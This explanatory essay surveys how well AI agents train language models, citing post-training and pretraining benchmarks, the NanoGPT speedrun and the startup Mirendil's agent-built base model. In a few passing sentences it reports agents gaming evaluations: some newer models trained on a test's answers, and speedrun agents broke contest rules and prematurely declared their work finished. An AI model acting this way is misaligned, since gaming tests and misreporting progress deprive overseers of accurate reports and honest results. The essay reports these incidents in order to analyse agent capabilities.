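In one set of runs on competition mathematics, the researchers required the agent to get a human reviewer's approval for its plan before training began. The agent proposed fine-tuning, but the reviewer told it to use fine-tuning only to teach the answer format and to spend most of the time on reinforcement learning. The agent found that the base model could already produce the format, so it skipped fine-tuning. It understood the new plan well enough to improve on it, but then stuck to that plan just as firmly. Its best result came within the first few training jobs. Most later versions scored zero, yet the agent kept adjusting settings and never went back to its best model.

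In the other intervention, the researchers started a new branch from the middle of a finished run, using the model the agent had at that point. They told the agent to switch to a named method that included reinforcement learning, and gave it only the time left in the original run. In another branch from the same point, they asked it to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative. The table compares these branches with how the original run continued, and with the average of the separate runs that had all three aids and no human guidance.

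| | School mathematics | Python functions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original continuation | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Told to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Average of separate unguided runs | 77.3% | 62.8% | about 1.7 of 30 |

One instruction to switch strategies raised the school mathematics score by 17.44 points and the Python score by 10.8 points. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, it decided each time that its strategy was sound and kept fine-tuning.

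The result is less impressive when compared with the separate runs. The original school mathematics run had the same aids as those runs but finished almost thirty points below their average, and it was still twelve points behind after the switch. On the other two tests, switching brought the agent roughly to the level that other runs reached without guidance. So the instruction improved runs that were going badly, but there is no sign that it took the agent beyond what it could do unguided in a better run. The researchers also chose when to switch and which method to switch to after seeing how each run ended, which an engineer supervising a live run could not do.

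### Whose judgement was missing

On one reading, these experiments divide the craft of training models according to Collins's distinctions. The skill library is relational knowledge that practitioners had written down in scattered places, and it passed to the agent easily. A person still had to supply the judgement to give up on a failing plan.

The evaluator was the same model as the agent, and it repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning. The model could therefore give the right advice when it was only reviewing the work, but did not act on that advice when it was in charge of the run. Lim and colleagues suggest that recent results and logs crowd out the larger question as a run gets longer. If so, the agent did not lack knowledge that only people have, and organising the work differently might be enough to fix the problem.

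For a beginner, the failed request to reconsider is the more worrying result. Anyone can ask an agent whether it is sure, but the agent changed course only when the researchers named another method. A beginner could have found that method's name in the evaluator's reviews, but would then have had to decide which of two copies of the same model to believe. Lim and colleagues did not test whether people without experience training models can do that.

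Persistence can also be the right choice, because a bug can make a sound method look like a bad one. In an extra run on competition mathematics, an agent using GLM-5.2 fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-4B. One solved one problem out of 30 and the other solved two. The agent then found that a settings file was cutting answers off after 2,048 tokens. With the limit corrected, each version solved seven.

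The controlled experiments are also small. They used one base model with 1.7 billion parameters, and scores for the same set-up often varied by several points across its three runs. Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's newest model, but the researchers found that Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave erratic results or trained on the test's answers. In one run, Fable 5 reached 54.3% on Python functions, compared with an average of 32.0% for Opus 4.6 by itself. In another, it spent about 72% of its time investigating slow training, leaving about 83 minutes for training and evaluation.

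### Making agents revise their plans

Several teams have since tried to remove the weakness by organising the work differently. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang et al., 2026) divides it among agents with separate roles. Worker agents each explore one direction, reviewer agents check the workers' conclusions against the original records, and a main agent decides what to pursue next. The main agent runs no experiments itself, so it has not spent hours on any one method when it makes that decision. A shared record lists every experiment and which earlier model it started from.

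Using Kimi K3 throughout, RSI-Master averaged 54.5 on PostTrainBench's seven tests with Qwen3-4B. The best of the other agent systems that Du and colleagues tested, a group of Kimi agents without reviewers, averaged 46.5. Without its reviewers, RSI-Master's average fell to 44.7, and its health-advice score dropped by more than half. These averages are not comparable with the benchmark's official scores because they are unweighted and the runs lasted twelve hours.

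Du and colleagues found eleven occasions on which a review changed what the main agent did next. They acknowledge that this does not show their system changes direction more often than others, because the other systems kept no comparable records. They also tried adding advice from a human expert halfway through a run on competition mathematics. The score rose from seven to eight correct answers out of 30, while the original run stayed at seven. A difference of one problem is too small to show that human judgement still helps.

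*TrainExplorer* measured how often its system changed strategy. At the start of each run, a planning agent reads summaries of more than 300 research papers and lists methods that might suit the task. The system then changes one part of the training process at a time, which isolates the effect of each change. It switched its training objective or data source between consecutive jobs 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code with the same underlying model, GLM-5.2. It scored 39.0 on PostTrainBench, compared with 31.7 for Claude Code. In a test with the smallest base model, removing the planning stage lowered the score by 5.3 points, and allowing several changes at once lowered it by 3.6.

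These results suggest that researchers can write down part of strategic judgement too. The list of methods comes from published papers, and the rule about changing one thing at a time is also Hugging Face's advice to human engineers. But *TrainExplorer*'s approach depends on published papers, so its developers expect it to help less in new or specialised fields, where less of the craft is in print.

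### Special training and newer models

Teams have also tried to build better judgement into the model itself. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen agents, but the agents did not learn to use a bigger model as a teacher because none of their training examples showed this. Large gains in creative writing often depend on using such a teacher.

In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 350 records of successful training projects and had an AI model judge whether each decision in them was sound. The model found fault with about 13% of the choices of data source. The researchers then fine-tuned GLM-5.3 to imitate only the messages in which every decision was sound, keeping the other messages as context. This raised its score with Qwen3-4B from 36.6 to 48.2 on version 1.2 of PostTrainBench, which has no function-calling test. Training it to imitate every message, including those with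 mistakes, raised the score only to 45.6.

The agent also chose good training objectives more often after the selective training (95% passed) than after training on everything (79%). GLM-5.3 did the judging, though, so the higher test scores are better evidence than the pass rates. Zheng and colleagues did not report how often the agent changed strategy.

The newest general models do even better without this special training. On the same version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53.7 and GPT-6 Astra 50.8, while Alibaba's official model scored 61.2. Fable 5.1 beat the official model on health advice, creative writing and Python functions, but scored less than half as much on competition mathematics. We can't tell from these scores whether the agents revised their plans. Newer models may fit the method to the task, as Gao and colleagues found that Fable 5 used a teacher model only for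 health advice and creative writing, where a teacher is especially useful.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model's work in much more detail. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight chips, worked as a team for 104 hours to turn Qwen3-4B into a single model that was good at six kinds of task, which PostTrainBench never requires. They could not use a stronger model, and nobody gave them research advice. The project cost about $12,000, mostly for chips. Their model averaged 67.3 on the tests they could see and 48.2 on a set they did not know about, compared with 66.5 and 47.9 for an official Alibaba release of the same size. Its average was higher because of a large lead on tasks that take many steps, but it was well behind the Alibaba release on logic and mathematics. Alibaba's separate reasoning model scored far higher than either.

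These agents did change methods, moving from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, then to averaging the parameters of several models, and finally to training the result on its own best answers. One agent noticed that its fine-tuned model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next word, as most of the tests required. Reinforcement learning did not help at first, because the model chose its words partly at random during practice and so rarely got stuck. The agent stopped the job and made the model choose the most likely word in a quarter of its practice answers, so that repetition lowered its reward. This change and a new set of practice problems raised the average score from 49.7 to 57.3, and the other three agents copied the idea.

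The agents were much less flexible about data. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of worked reasoning as their main source, without testing it against another. They looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets available. On the second day, one agent noticed that every model the team had fine-tuned depended on that collection, and trained a model on other data. It scored about seven points below the team's best model, so the agent dropped it. Zhou and colleagues consider this lack of variety the clearest limit on what the agents achieved. They think a team of different models might agree less quickly, but have not tested this.

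Conditions were also much easier than in Lim and colleagues' experiments. Zhou and colleagues supplied working programs for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging models, so the agents could try another method with little effort. Opus 4.6 had to write its own reinforcement learning program within a ten-hour limit, so not using reinforcement learning may have been partly a reasonable response to the risk. Better tools and more time may therefore explain some of the difference between the two models. Even with both, the Opus 5.5 agents were not careful about whether the answers in their training data were correct. One agent noticed that some answers looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

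## PreTrainBench and the NanoGPT speedrun: agents that train models from scratch

In all of these experiments, somebody else had already pretrained the model. PreTrainBench, which came out in December 2026, tests whether agents can do the pretraining too. An agent gets 16 H100 chips, 24 hours and open access to the internet, and has to train a language model from scratch. It chooses the architecture and finds the data itself. PreTrainBench then evaluates the finished model on 22 tests.

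Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 35.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 34.7. Some human-built reference models scored lower than both, and others scored higher. Claude Fable 5.2 did poorly, which is surprising because its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had beaten GPT-6 Astra at post-training. Fable 5.2 may have made one bad choice early on. A pretraining run takes most of a day, so an agent that starts badly has little time to start again.

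The reference models give a rough idea of how good the agents' models are, but they are a poor measure of skill because a model's score depends on both how much compute went into it and how well its makers used that compute. For a fair comparison, people and agents need to use the same chips for the same time.

### A published recipe on the same chips

Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a smaller task in *Singularity-Bench*. Each agent had 12 hours on four GB300s, which are newer and much faster than H100s. It started with nanoGPT, a short public program for training small language models, and eight million web documents, but had no internet access. The researchers scored each model by its perplexity on 4,007 documents the agents had not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 13 means that the model is,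 on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 13 equally likely tokens.

The human baseline was the published recipe for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It scored 14.17. Four of the 11 agents did better: Claude Opus 5.5 (12.77), Claude Opus 5 (12.89), GPT-6.1 Sol (13.33), and the open-weight Kimi K3 running in Claude Code (13.60). An agent using MiniMax M3 never saved a model.

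Opus 5.5 beat the recipe using about half as many arithmetic operations. It first measured how fast the chips could train, then chose a model small enough to train on plenty of text in the time available. Its main run was under way after 44 minutes, and it based the run's schedule on elapsed time so that training would finish properly before the deadline. By contrast, Opus 4.5's first job on PostTrainBench would have taken about fifteen hours, when the total time allowed was ten.

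However, the human recipe was at a disadvantage because its designers wrote it for a run of trillions of tokens, and this test used 31 billion. Training usually ends with the adjustments to the model shrinking towards zero. This phase took up the last 1.3% of training in the OLMo 2 run, while Opus 5.5 gave it the last 40%. An experienced engineer with 12 hours would probably have made a similar change. So Opus 5.5 did better on a small budget than a recipe that hadn't been adapted for one, but nobody has yet measured it against an expert working to the same deadline.

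Much of the difference between agents came from software engineering. The five best agents got compiled code (code translated in advance into efficient instructions for the chip) to work on the GB300s, which was difficult because the chips were new. They sustained 795 to 923 trillion operations per second on each chip. The others sustained 307 to 513 trillion, so their models received less training.

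All the agents had to use the same web documents in this task, but another task in the same benchmark tested their choice of data. The agents had 12 hours to continue training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using any mixture of 15 public datasets, before a fixed stage of reinforcement learning. Five of the 11 agents did worse than a mixture that gave every dataset an equal share, and four of those left the model worse than if they had done nothing. Opus 5.5 scored 0.319, compared with 0.175 for a published human mixture. Much of its lead came from training the model to finish its reasoning within the length limit and to answer in the form that the tests accept.

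### Finding a recipe and inventing one

PreTrainBench agents can search the whole internet, which has complete recipes for models of this size, including Hugging Face's playbook. A good score may therefore mean only that an agent found a public recipe and followed it. An agent without internet access could still follow a public recipe, because it learned from papers and code during its own training. For example, Opus 5.5 replaced OLMo 2's optimizer with Muon, a public method that it evidently did not need to look up.

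The objection is serious for anyone using these benchmarks to measure research ability. A leading AI company wants to know whether agents can find improvements that nobody has published. An agent that relies on the best known recipe may be no use for that, and the agents in *AutoEmbed* failed to improve a model when experts had already applied such a recipe to it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) tests original discovery directly.

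Agents sometimes produce designs that look new. In doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), an agent examined small networks during training, worked out what they were failing to learn, and added layers containing short programs it had written. On a set of classical algorithm problems, these layers raised accuracy from 33% to 79% at problem sizes not seen in training. It is hard to describe this as copying a recipe, though the results are early and the networks are far smaller than commercial models.

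The objection matters much less to the question of who can build capable models. A newcomer who wants a model about as good as other people's needs to find a good recipe, get it running on the chips they have, and adjust it to their budget. None of this requires a new method, so it makes no difference to them whether the agent invented anything. The TEA laser builders in Britain were also copying a published invention, and those who had only the publications failed.

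Agents have only recently become able to do this. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents a working training program and asked them to reproduce 19 improvements that people had already made to it. The agents struggled even when they were given detailed hints. A year later, Opus 5.5 was making several such improvements in one run without hints.

Relying on public recipes takes more computing if the best ones are secret. The AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computing. Magic puts the cost of its run at roughly $500,000, so DeepSeek's recipe would cost about $25 million at the same prices. The comparison is based on loss, which can mislead, and Magic has not published its recipe. But even if private recipes are ten times as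 efficient, a newcomer with an agent and the public literature can still train an equally good model if they can pay for ten times the computing.

### How small the runs are

PreTrainBench gives each agent 16 × 24 = 384 chip-hours. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) lists an earlier public project that used eight H100s for 33 hours and cost about $1,000, or $3.80 per chip-hour. At that price, one PreTrainBench run costs about $1,450. Fees for using the agent add little. In *Singularity-Bench*, the pretraining task cost $44.70 with Opus 5.5 and $5.07 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

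The number of arithmetic operations is a better basis for comparing runs on different chips. An H100 can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training, and a well-tuned program might achieve 40% of that. One run would then amount to:

16 chips × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations

Real runs can be less efficient. A standard estimate of the operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For SmolLM3, this gives 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (11 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²³. Spread over the main run's 276,480 chip-hours, that is about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip, half the rate assumed above. At SmolLM3's rate, a PreTrainBench run would use about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

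Magic says that a fiftieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro, a recent large model, is about half of what GPT-3 took. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, so DeepSeek V4 Pro took around 50 × 1.6 × 10²³, or 8 × 10²⁴. That is between 14,000 and 29,000 times as much as a PreTrainBench run, and an agent with 16 H100s would need at least 39 years to do the same amount of training. The leading American companies do not publish comparable figures, but their largest runs are probably bigger.

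OpenRSI, an early-stage project to build benchmarks for AI research agents, plans a larger pretraining task with 18,432 H100-hours per run. This is 48 times PreTrainBench's budget but only a fifteenth of the compute used for SmolLM3's main run.

| Training run | Approximate operations | Compared with PreTrainBench |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5's model in *Singularity-Bench* | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.2 to 0.4 times |
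| PreTrainBench | 2.8 to 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Vergnes's hobby model | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3 to 5 times |
| OpenRSI's planned task | 1.3 to 2.7 × 10²² | 48 times |
| SmolLM3, main run | 2 × 10²³ | 360 to 720 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 × 10²⁴ | 14,000 to 29,000 times |

PreTrainBench thus tests training at a scale a hobbyist can manage. Vergnes wrote his training software in the evenings, drawing heavily on the public project nanochat, and tested it on a gaming card. He then trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters on eight newer, rented chips, in a run that took 43 hours and cost $998. People willing to learn how could already train models of this size on their own. An agent spares them the learning, which is a real change, but it does not give them a model that competes with DeepSeek's.

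### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, started by the engineer Keller Jordan, to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Competitors train a model with 124 million parameters until its loss on a collection of web text falls to 3.28. In the main version, they try to do this in the shortest time on eight H100s and may change almost anything except the data. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, describes the newer optimizer version, which he considers closer to research. Competitors in this version may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the schedule and the model's starting values, and they try to reach the target in the fewest steps, meaning updates to the model. The time each step takes doesn't count, so faster code doesn't help, and competitors have to find a better way for the model to learn from the same text.

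The contest is useful for testing agents because it has a public history of human progress. Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power and training tools, ran agents on the optimizer version 153 times, using 18 models. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), each agent had eight H200s (H100s with more memory) and no internet access. It started with a well-tuned program that needed 3,290 steps, and knew only that something better existed. The best human entry claimed 2,600 steps. If an agent gets down to S steps, the share of the gap it has closed is:

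(3,290 − S) / (3,290 − 2,600)

Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 564 steps of the 690-step gap, or 81.7%. To claim a result, an agent had to train the model eight times from different random starting points, and the average loss had to be below the target by a margin that chance would produce about once in a thousand tries.

The results below come from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which lists the best run for each model. Some runs lasted much longer than others, so the table also gives the position after 24 hours.

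| Agent's model | Open weights | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Days | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | Yes | 3,200 | 3,150 | 1.8 | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 3,205 | 3,205 | 1.1 | 12.3% |
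| GPT-5.5 | No | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | 3,240 | 3,240 | 1.6 | 7.2% |

The best open-weight agent, Kimi K3, came third among the models, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and almost level with Opus 5. The previous version closed only 7.2% of the gap. Kimi K3 was also the only open-weight model to beat the OLMo 2 recipe in *Singularity-Bench*, though in only one of two scaffolds. The other open-weight agents were well behind, although DeepSeek V4 Pro had been running for little more than a day. Anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3 privately, so its maker cannot withdraw it from people who already have the weights.

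These figures are favourable for every model because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs, then continued only the most promising one after about a day. Two runs of the same model typically ended the first day 54 steps apart, which is almost eight percentage points of the gap, so small differences in the ranking mean little. A person using an agent could also start several runs and keep the best, but would have to pay for all of them. Fable 5's run alone used about 1,670 chip-hours, more than four times PreTrainBench's allowance.

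### How the better agents ran experiments

According to Prime Intellect, almost all the agents had similar ideas, and the better ones tested them more carefully. The loss varies a little with the random starting point, so a small improvement is hard to tell from luck. Weaker agents rejected whole families of methods after a single run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice gave up a useful method because of bugs it had introduced. One researcher Owen interviewed in 2024 had worried about this kind of mistake.

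The stronger agents ran borderline ideas three times and did all eight runs only for the most promising ones. They also retried ideas that had failed, because a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. Opus 5 beat its own best result with a setting it had tried before. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried combining pairs of changes that had each hurt on their own, and one late retest cut 31 steps.

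Prime Intellect had given the agents an estimate of the random variation that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself instead of relying on the estimate, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the table. In 42, it also found that the same program with the same starting point gives slightly different results each time, because the chips do not always do arithmetic in the same order. This second kind of variation is much smaller, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes from the same starting point and detect differences that would otherwise take many more runs to detect.

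The best agents in this contest are good at choosing experiments and judging how much to trust the results, skills that published recipes rarely convey. They are also less rigid than the agents Lim and colleagues studied. But the contest fixes the goal, the data and the model, and every experiment returns a clear number within about an hour, so an agent has little to reconsider except its own earlier tests.

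None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that every successful ingredient resembled something already in the literature, and could not tell whether the contest or the models were responsible for the lack of new methods. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), which describes an earlier Prime Intellect experiment, points to the same weakness. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had internet access and about 14,000 chip-hours. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990 at the time, largely by combining and tuning methods that people had recently posted on the contest's public page. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

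Those agents needed help too. People stepped in about 100 times over two weeks, mostly to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the rules or kept trying only one method. Opus 4.7 lost about 22 hours in its first session because it kept declaring its work finished and waiting for instructions. Three months later, Fable 5 beat both 2,990 and 2,930 steps by a wide margin without access to the public page, though it may have learned some of the page's methods in its own training. Even so, a person with no knowledge of optimizers could have started that run and ended up with a better recipe than the contest's human competitors had in May.

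Agents have done much worse on NanoGPT-Bench, another version of this test, which was made by the company Intology and is cited by Prime Intellect. With about 2.7 days on eight H100s, they recovered less than 10% of the progress humans made in five months. The time limit and the models probably explain part of the difference. The starting point may also contribute, since the early improvements to a recipe are usually the easiest to find.

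### Large clusters and long runs

Together, these tests cover much of what the SmolLM3 engineers did before their main run. Agents choose an architecture, find and mix data, write efficient training code, tune an optimizer, judge noisy experiments and plan a run to fit a deadline.

They cover much less of what happened afterwards. H100s usually come eight to a server, so PreTrainBench agents probably have to link two servers to use their 16 chips. SmolLM3 needed 48 servers, and the largest runs use thousands of chips. A model of one or two billion parameters fits on a single chip, so agents training one don't have to split it across chips, and they didn't have to on PostTrainBench either. Hardware rarely fails during a day on 16 chips, but it fails routinely during months on thousands of chips, and the team then has to find the broken part, replace it and resume from a saved copy without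 losing much work.

Some faults appear only after long training, as SmolLM3's did after about a trillion tokens. A PreTrainBench agent training a 2-billion-parameter model could process far fewer in 24 hours, perhaps 25 to 45 billion. A failed run also loses only a day and about $1,450, so the agent never faces as hard a decision as Hugging Face's engineers did.

The largest omission may be the step from small experiments to a big run. Fable 5 carried out 811 experiments in the speedrun, nearly all on the same model used to determine its score. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run can't do a full-size trial run first, so it has to predict from much smaller models which changes will still help at full size. Prime Intellect itself is not strongly convinced that the methods its agents found would work in a larger model.

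## Mirendil-Base: a large model trained by one researcher with agents

In October 2026, the San Francisco startup Mirendil reported in a post titled "Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team" that one researcher working with agents had built Mirendil-Base, a base model for coding with between 100 and 500 billion parameters. The project took three and a half months and cost less than $10 million in compute, a budget thousands of times larger than that of a PreTrainBench run. According to the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, a model of this size usually takes dozens of people or more, and hundreds at the biggest companies (*什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？*, 2026).

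### What the agents did and what the researcher decided

Mirendil wanted to see how far one person could get with agents, so it made the task hard. The researcher could not use an existing pretraining framework or inherit any code. The project did rely on PyTorch and JAX, two free libraries that handle the arithmetic of neural networks, and the agents could look at popular open-source projects as examples. In just over a hundred days, the researcher and the agents produced everything else, including the training software, the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the programs that prepare the data.

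A newcomer would have no reason to follow these rules, since free frameworks already do much of this work. But the rules make the project a harder test, because the agents had to write software that other teams can download.

All the training data was public, mostly open-source code from GitHub, web pages and published datasets. Mirendil bought no data and generated none with AI. Its agents ran on capable models, but it did no distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Some of the best PostTrainBench runs did use distillation.

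The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed failures. The researcher decided what to try and which results to trust, and stepped in when necessary. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) also stressed that a person directed the work and assessed the results. The project is probably a 3 or a 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation.

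The share of code that agents wrote is a poor guide to how much of the skill they supplied. 字母榜 mentions that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and Anthropic still employs many researchers. Hugging Face's decision to throw away a trillion tokens of training required no code. The 99% figure also doesn't show how often the researcher had to correct the agents. People often stepped in during Prime Intellect's earlier and far smaller speedrun experiment.

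Still, Mirendil's researcher supplied the strategic judgement that Lim and colleagues' agents lacked. With that judgement supplied, Mirendil's agents executed well enough to produce a large model.

### How large the project was

*Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the budget covered the agents' fees, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final training run. At $3.80 per chip-hour, the price used above for PreTrainBench, $10 million would pay for about 2.6 million H100-hours, or roughly a thousand chips running for the whole three and a half months. With the same range of efficiency as before, those chips would perform 2 to 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 10 to 20 times as many as SmolLM3's main run used, and between a quarter and a half of what it took to train DeepSeek V4 Pro.

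The final run must have used less than this, since the money also paid for everything else. But Mirendil has a long-term agreement to use Google's AI chips as well as Nvidia's, and may pay less than $3.80. Either way, the project was much closer in scale to a leading open-weight model than to anything in the benchmarks.

The agents also had to write code that splits the model across many chips, a skill the benchmarks hardly tested. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so even a model at the bottom of Mirendil's range would need around 1.6 terabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The finished model is good evidence that agents can write this code when an expert is in charge.

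It is less clear whether the agents made the project cheap. Mirendil attributes its efficiency to a better architecture, a carefully tuned data mixture, other data work, and faster kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip. Magic, another small company of specialists, reported in September that it had scaled its own recipe up to a run costing about $4 million. The resulting model predicted text better than every publicly available open base model. A good recipe can evidently make pretraining cheap, and it may depend as much on the people who directed the experiments as on the agents that ran them.

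### Predicting unseen code

Mirendil tested the model by measuring how well it predicted code it had not been trained on. The measure is cross-entropy, which is the same thing as the loss that engineers watch during training. At each point in a file, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The score depends on the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next:

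cross-entropy = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(actual next piece, given the text before it)

A model that was always certain and always right would score zero. N can be the number of tokens, but models divide text into tokens differently, so researchers usually count bytes when they compare models. One byte is about one character of code.

On seven code repositories that Mirendil had kept out of training, Mirendil-Base had an average loss of 0.222, where lower is better, according to the technology reporter 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*. It came second to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which averaged 0.193, and ahead of GLM-5.3 and the base versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron-550B. Mirendil-Base's loss was 15% higher than Kimi K3's. If the scores are in bits per byte, Mirendil-Base would need 222 bits to encode a thousand characters of code, and Kimi K3 would need 193.

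The real gap between the two is probably wider, because Kimi K3 won despite having been post-trained. 字母榜 points out that base models usually do better on this measure than post-trained models, because post-training shifts a model from plain prediction towards answering requests. The comparisons with DeepSeek and Nemotron are fairer in this respect, since all three are base models.

Those comparisons also favour Mirendil-Base because it specialises in code. Its maker could spend the whole budget on coding ability, while the other companies were building general-purpose models. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes a system that also handles images and general knowledge work. A PostTrainBench agent had a similar advantage when it beat Google's version of Gemma at function calling.

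Mirendil-Base's smaller size counts in its favour, however. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, at least five times as many. It is a mixture-of-experts model, made up of many subnetworks called experts. It uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so it does far less computation per token than its total size suggests. But its full set of parameters still gives it much more room to store what it has learned.

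Low cross-entropy is a good sign that pretraining went well, but it does not show that a model can fix a bug, build a working program or follow a long set of instructions. MoveTheNeedle.news makes the same point about software fixes, which need a separate evaluation. A model can predict the next line of an existing file well because programmers repeat themselves and follow conventions. But when it writes its own program, one wrong line can stop the program from working.

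### Fern and the larger models

Mirendil gave the base model a short round of post-training and announced the result, Fern 0.1, in late October. 杨 (2026) reports in *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* that the model can take in 10 million tokens at once. That is about 23 megabytes of code, or nearly half a million lines, enough for the whole of Megatron-LM, a large public framework for training models. It could also hold several days of an agent's records.

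Mirendil intends Fern for people who train models, and wants it to read training logs, find faults in research code and search pretraining data for duplicates and contamination. Similar jobs took up much of Hugging Face's time on SmolLM3. There is little evidence so far that Fern does them well. At launch, Mirendil had confirmed Fern's basic ability to handle long inputs on a benchmark called RULER and promised fuller results later. A model with that ability may still miss the one line in several days of logs that explains a failure.

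Two larger base models were also in training in October. Mirendil-Base-Large, with between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters, was 80% finished. Mirendil-Base-XL, with between 2 and 10 trillion, was 19% finished but had almost caught up with Large's score at that point. Mirendil says both were improving about as fast as it had predicted from smaller models.

If the XL run continues this way, it will be more impressive than Mirendil-Base. PreTrainBench and the speedrun did not show whether methods that agents develop on small models still work on much larger ones, and XL is at least four times as large as Mirendil-Base could be. But faults can appear late in training, as Hugging Face found, and four fifths of the XL run was still to come. The figures of one researcher and $10 million apply only to Mirendil-Base, and a model of several trillion parameters would normally cost much more.

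### Whose skill it was

Mirendil's founders had already spent years building large models. Behnam Neyshabur was a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, where he co-led the team behind Minerva, a language model for mathematics. He then joined Anthropic and co-led a team trying to build an AI scientist. Harsh Mehta worked with him on mathematical reasoning and coding for Google's Gemini models. At Anthropic, Mehta started the company's effort to automate AI research and built the first version of its internal system for it. Both left Anthropic in December 2025 to start Mirendil.

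The people they hired have similar backgrounds. Kleiner Perkins, one of the company's investors, introduces two of them in its essay *mirendil building the system that builds systems*. Shayan Salehian was an early engineer at xAI who worked on post-training and the Grok models, and Tara Rezaei was a student researcher at OpenAI. By October, Mirendil had about 20 employees, who came from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

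So the researcher's colleagues included some of the most experienced model builders in the industry. Even if none of them wrote code for the project, a conversation over lunch could have saved weeks of work. Collins's laser builders depended on this kind of contact. The rule against inherited code did not exclude the tacit knowledge that people had gained on earlier projects.

Some expertise may also have gone into the agents. Mirendil's main product is Lor, a platform on which hundreds of agents write code and run experiments for days at a time. Mirendil (2026) says that the company uses Lor every day. If the researcher used Lor or an earlier version of it, the project benefited from tools that specialists had designed for this purpose. Such tools could make a substantial difference, since the structured procedures in *AutoTrainess* and the reviewers in *RSI-Master* raised agents' scores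 considerably.

For these reasons, Mirendil-Base is strong evidence that agents save labour but weak evidence that they replace skill. The researcher's decisions may have been fairly routine, and a careful beginner who asked the agents for advice would have made most of them too. Or a few of those decisions may have saved the project, and a beginner would have got them wrong without noticing. Mirendil would have to give the same agents and budget to someone who had never trained a model to find out which is closer to the truth.

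The agents probably did replace some skill, though. Large companies give architecture, data cleaning, kernels and the running of chip clusters to different specialists, and few people are expert in all of them. Mirendil's researcher most likely relied on agents for work that he or she could not have done well alone, but within a field he or she already knew. Somebody who has trained large models knows roughly how fast a cluster should run and what a healthy loss curve looks like, and can spot problems even in a part of the system they could not have built.

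### Has the threshold fallen?

Mirendil argues that, until recently, the main obstacle to pretraining a competitive model was assembling a team of experts, which takes years. With agents doing the hands-on work, the company says the limits are now compute, data and the judgement of the person directing the agents. It expects researchers to work much like the head of a small laboratory, choosing research directions and deciding which experiments get compute. A chip designer, a robotics laboratory or a hospital could then train a model on its own data instead of adapting a general one.

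When Mirendil announced in November that it had raised another $1 billion, it summed up the change by saying that "the size of your team stops limiting what you can build". Its investors are betting on this idea, and the company hopes to sell Lor to the people that statement describes.

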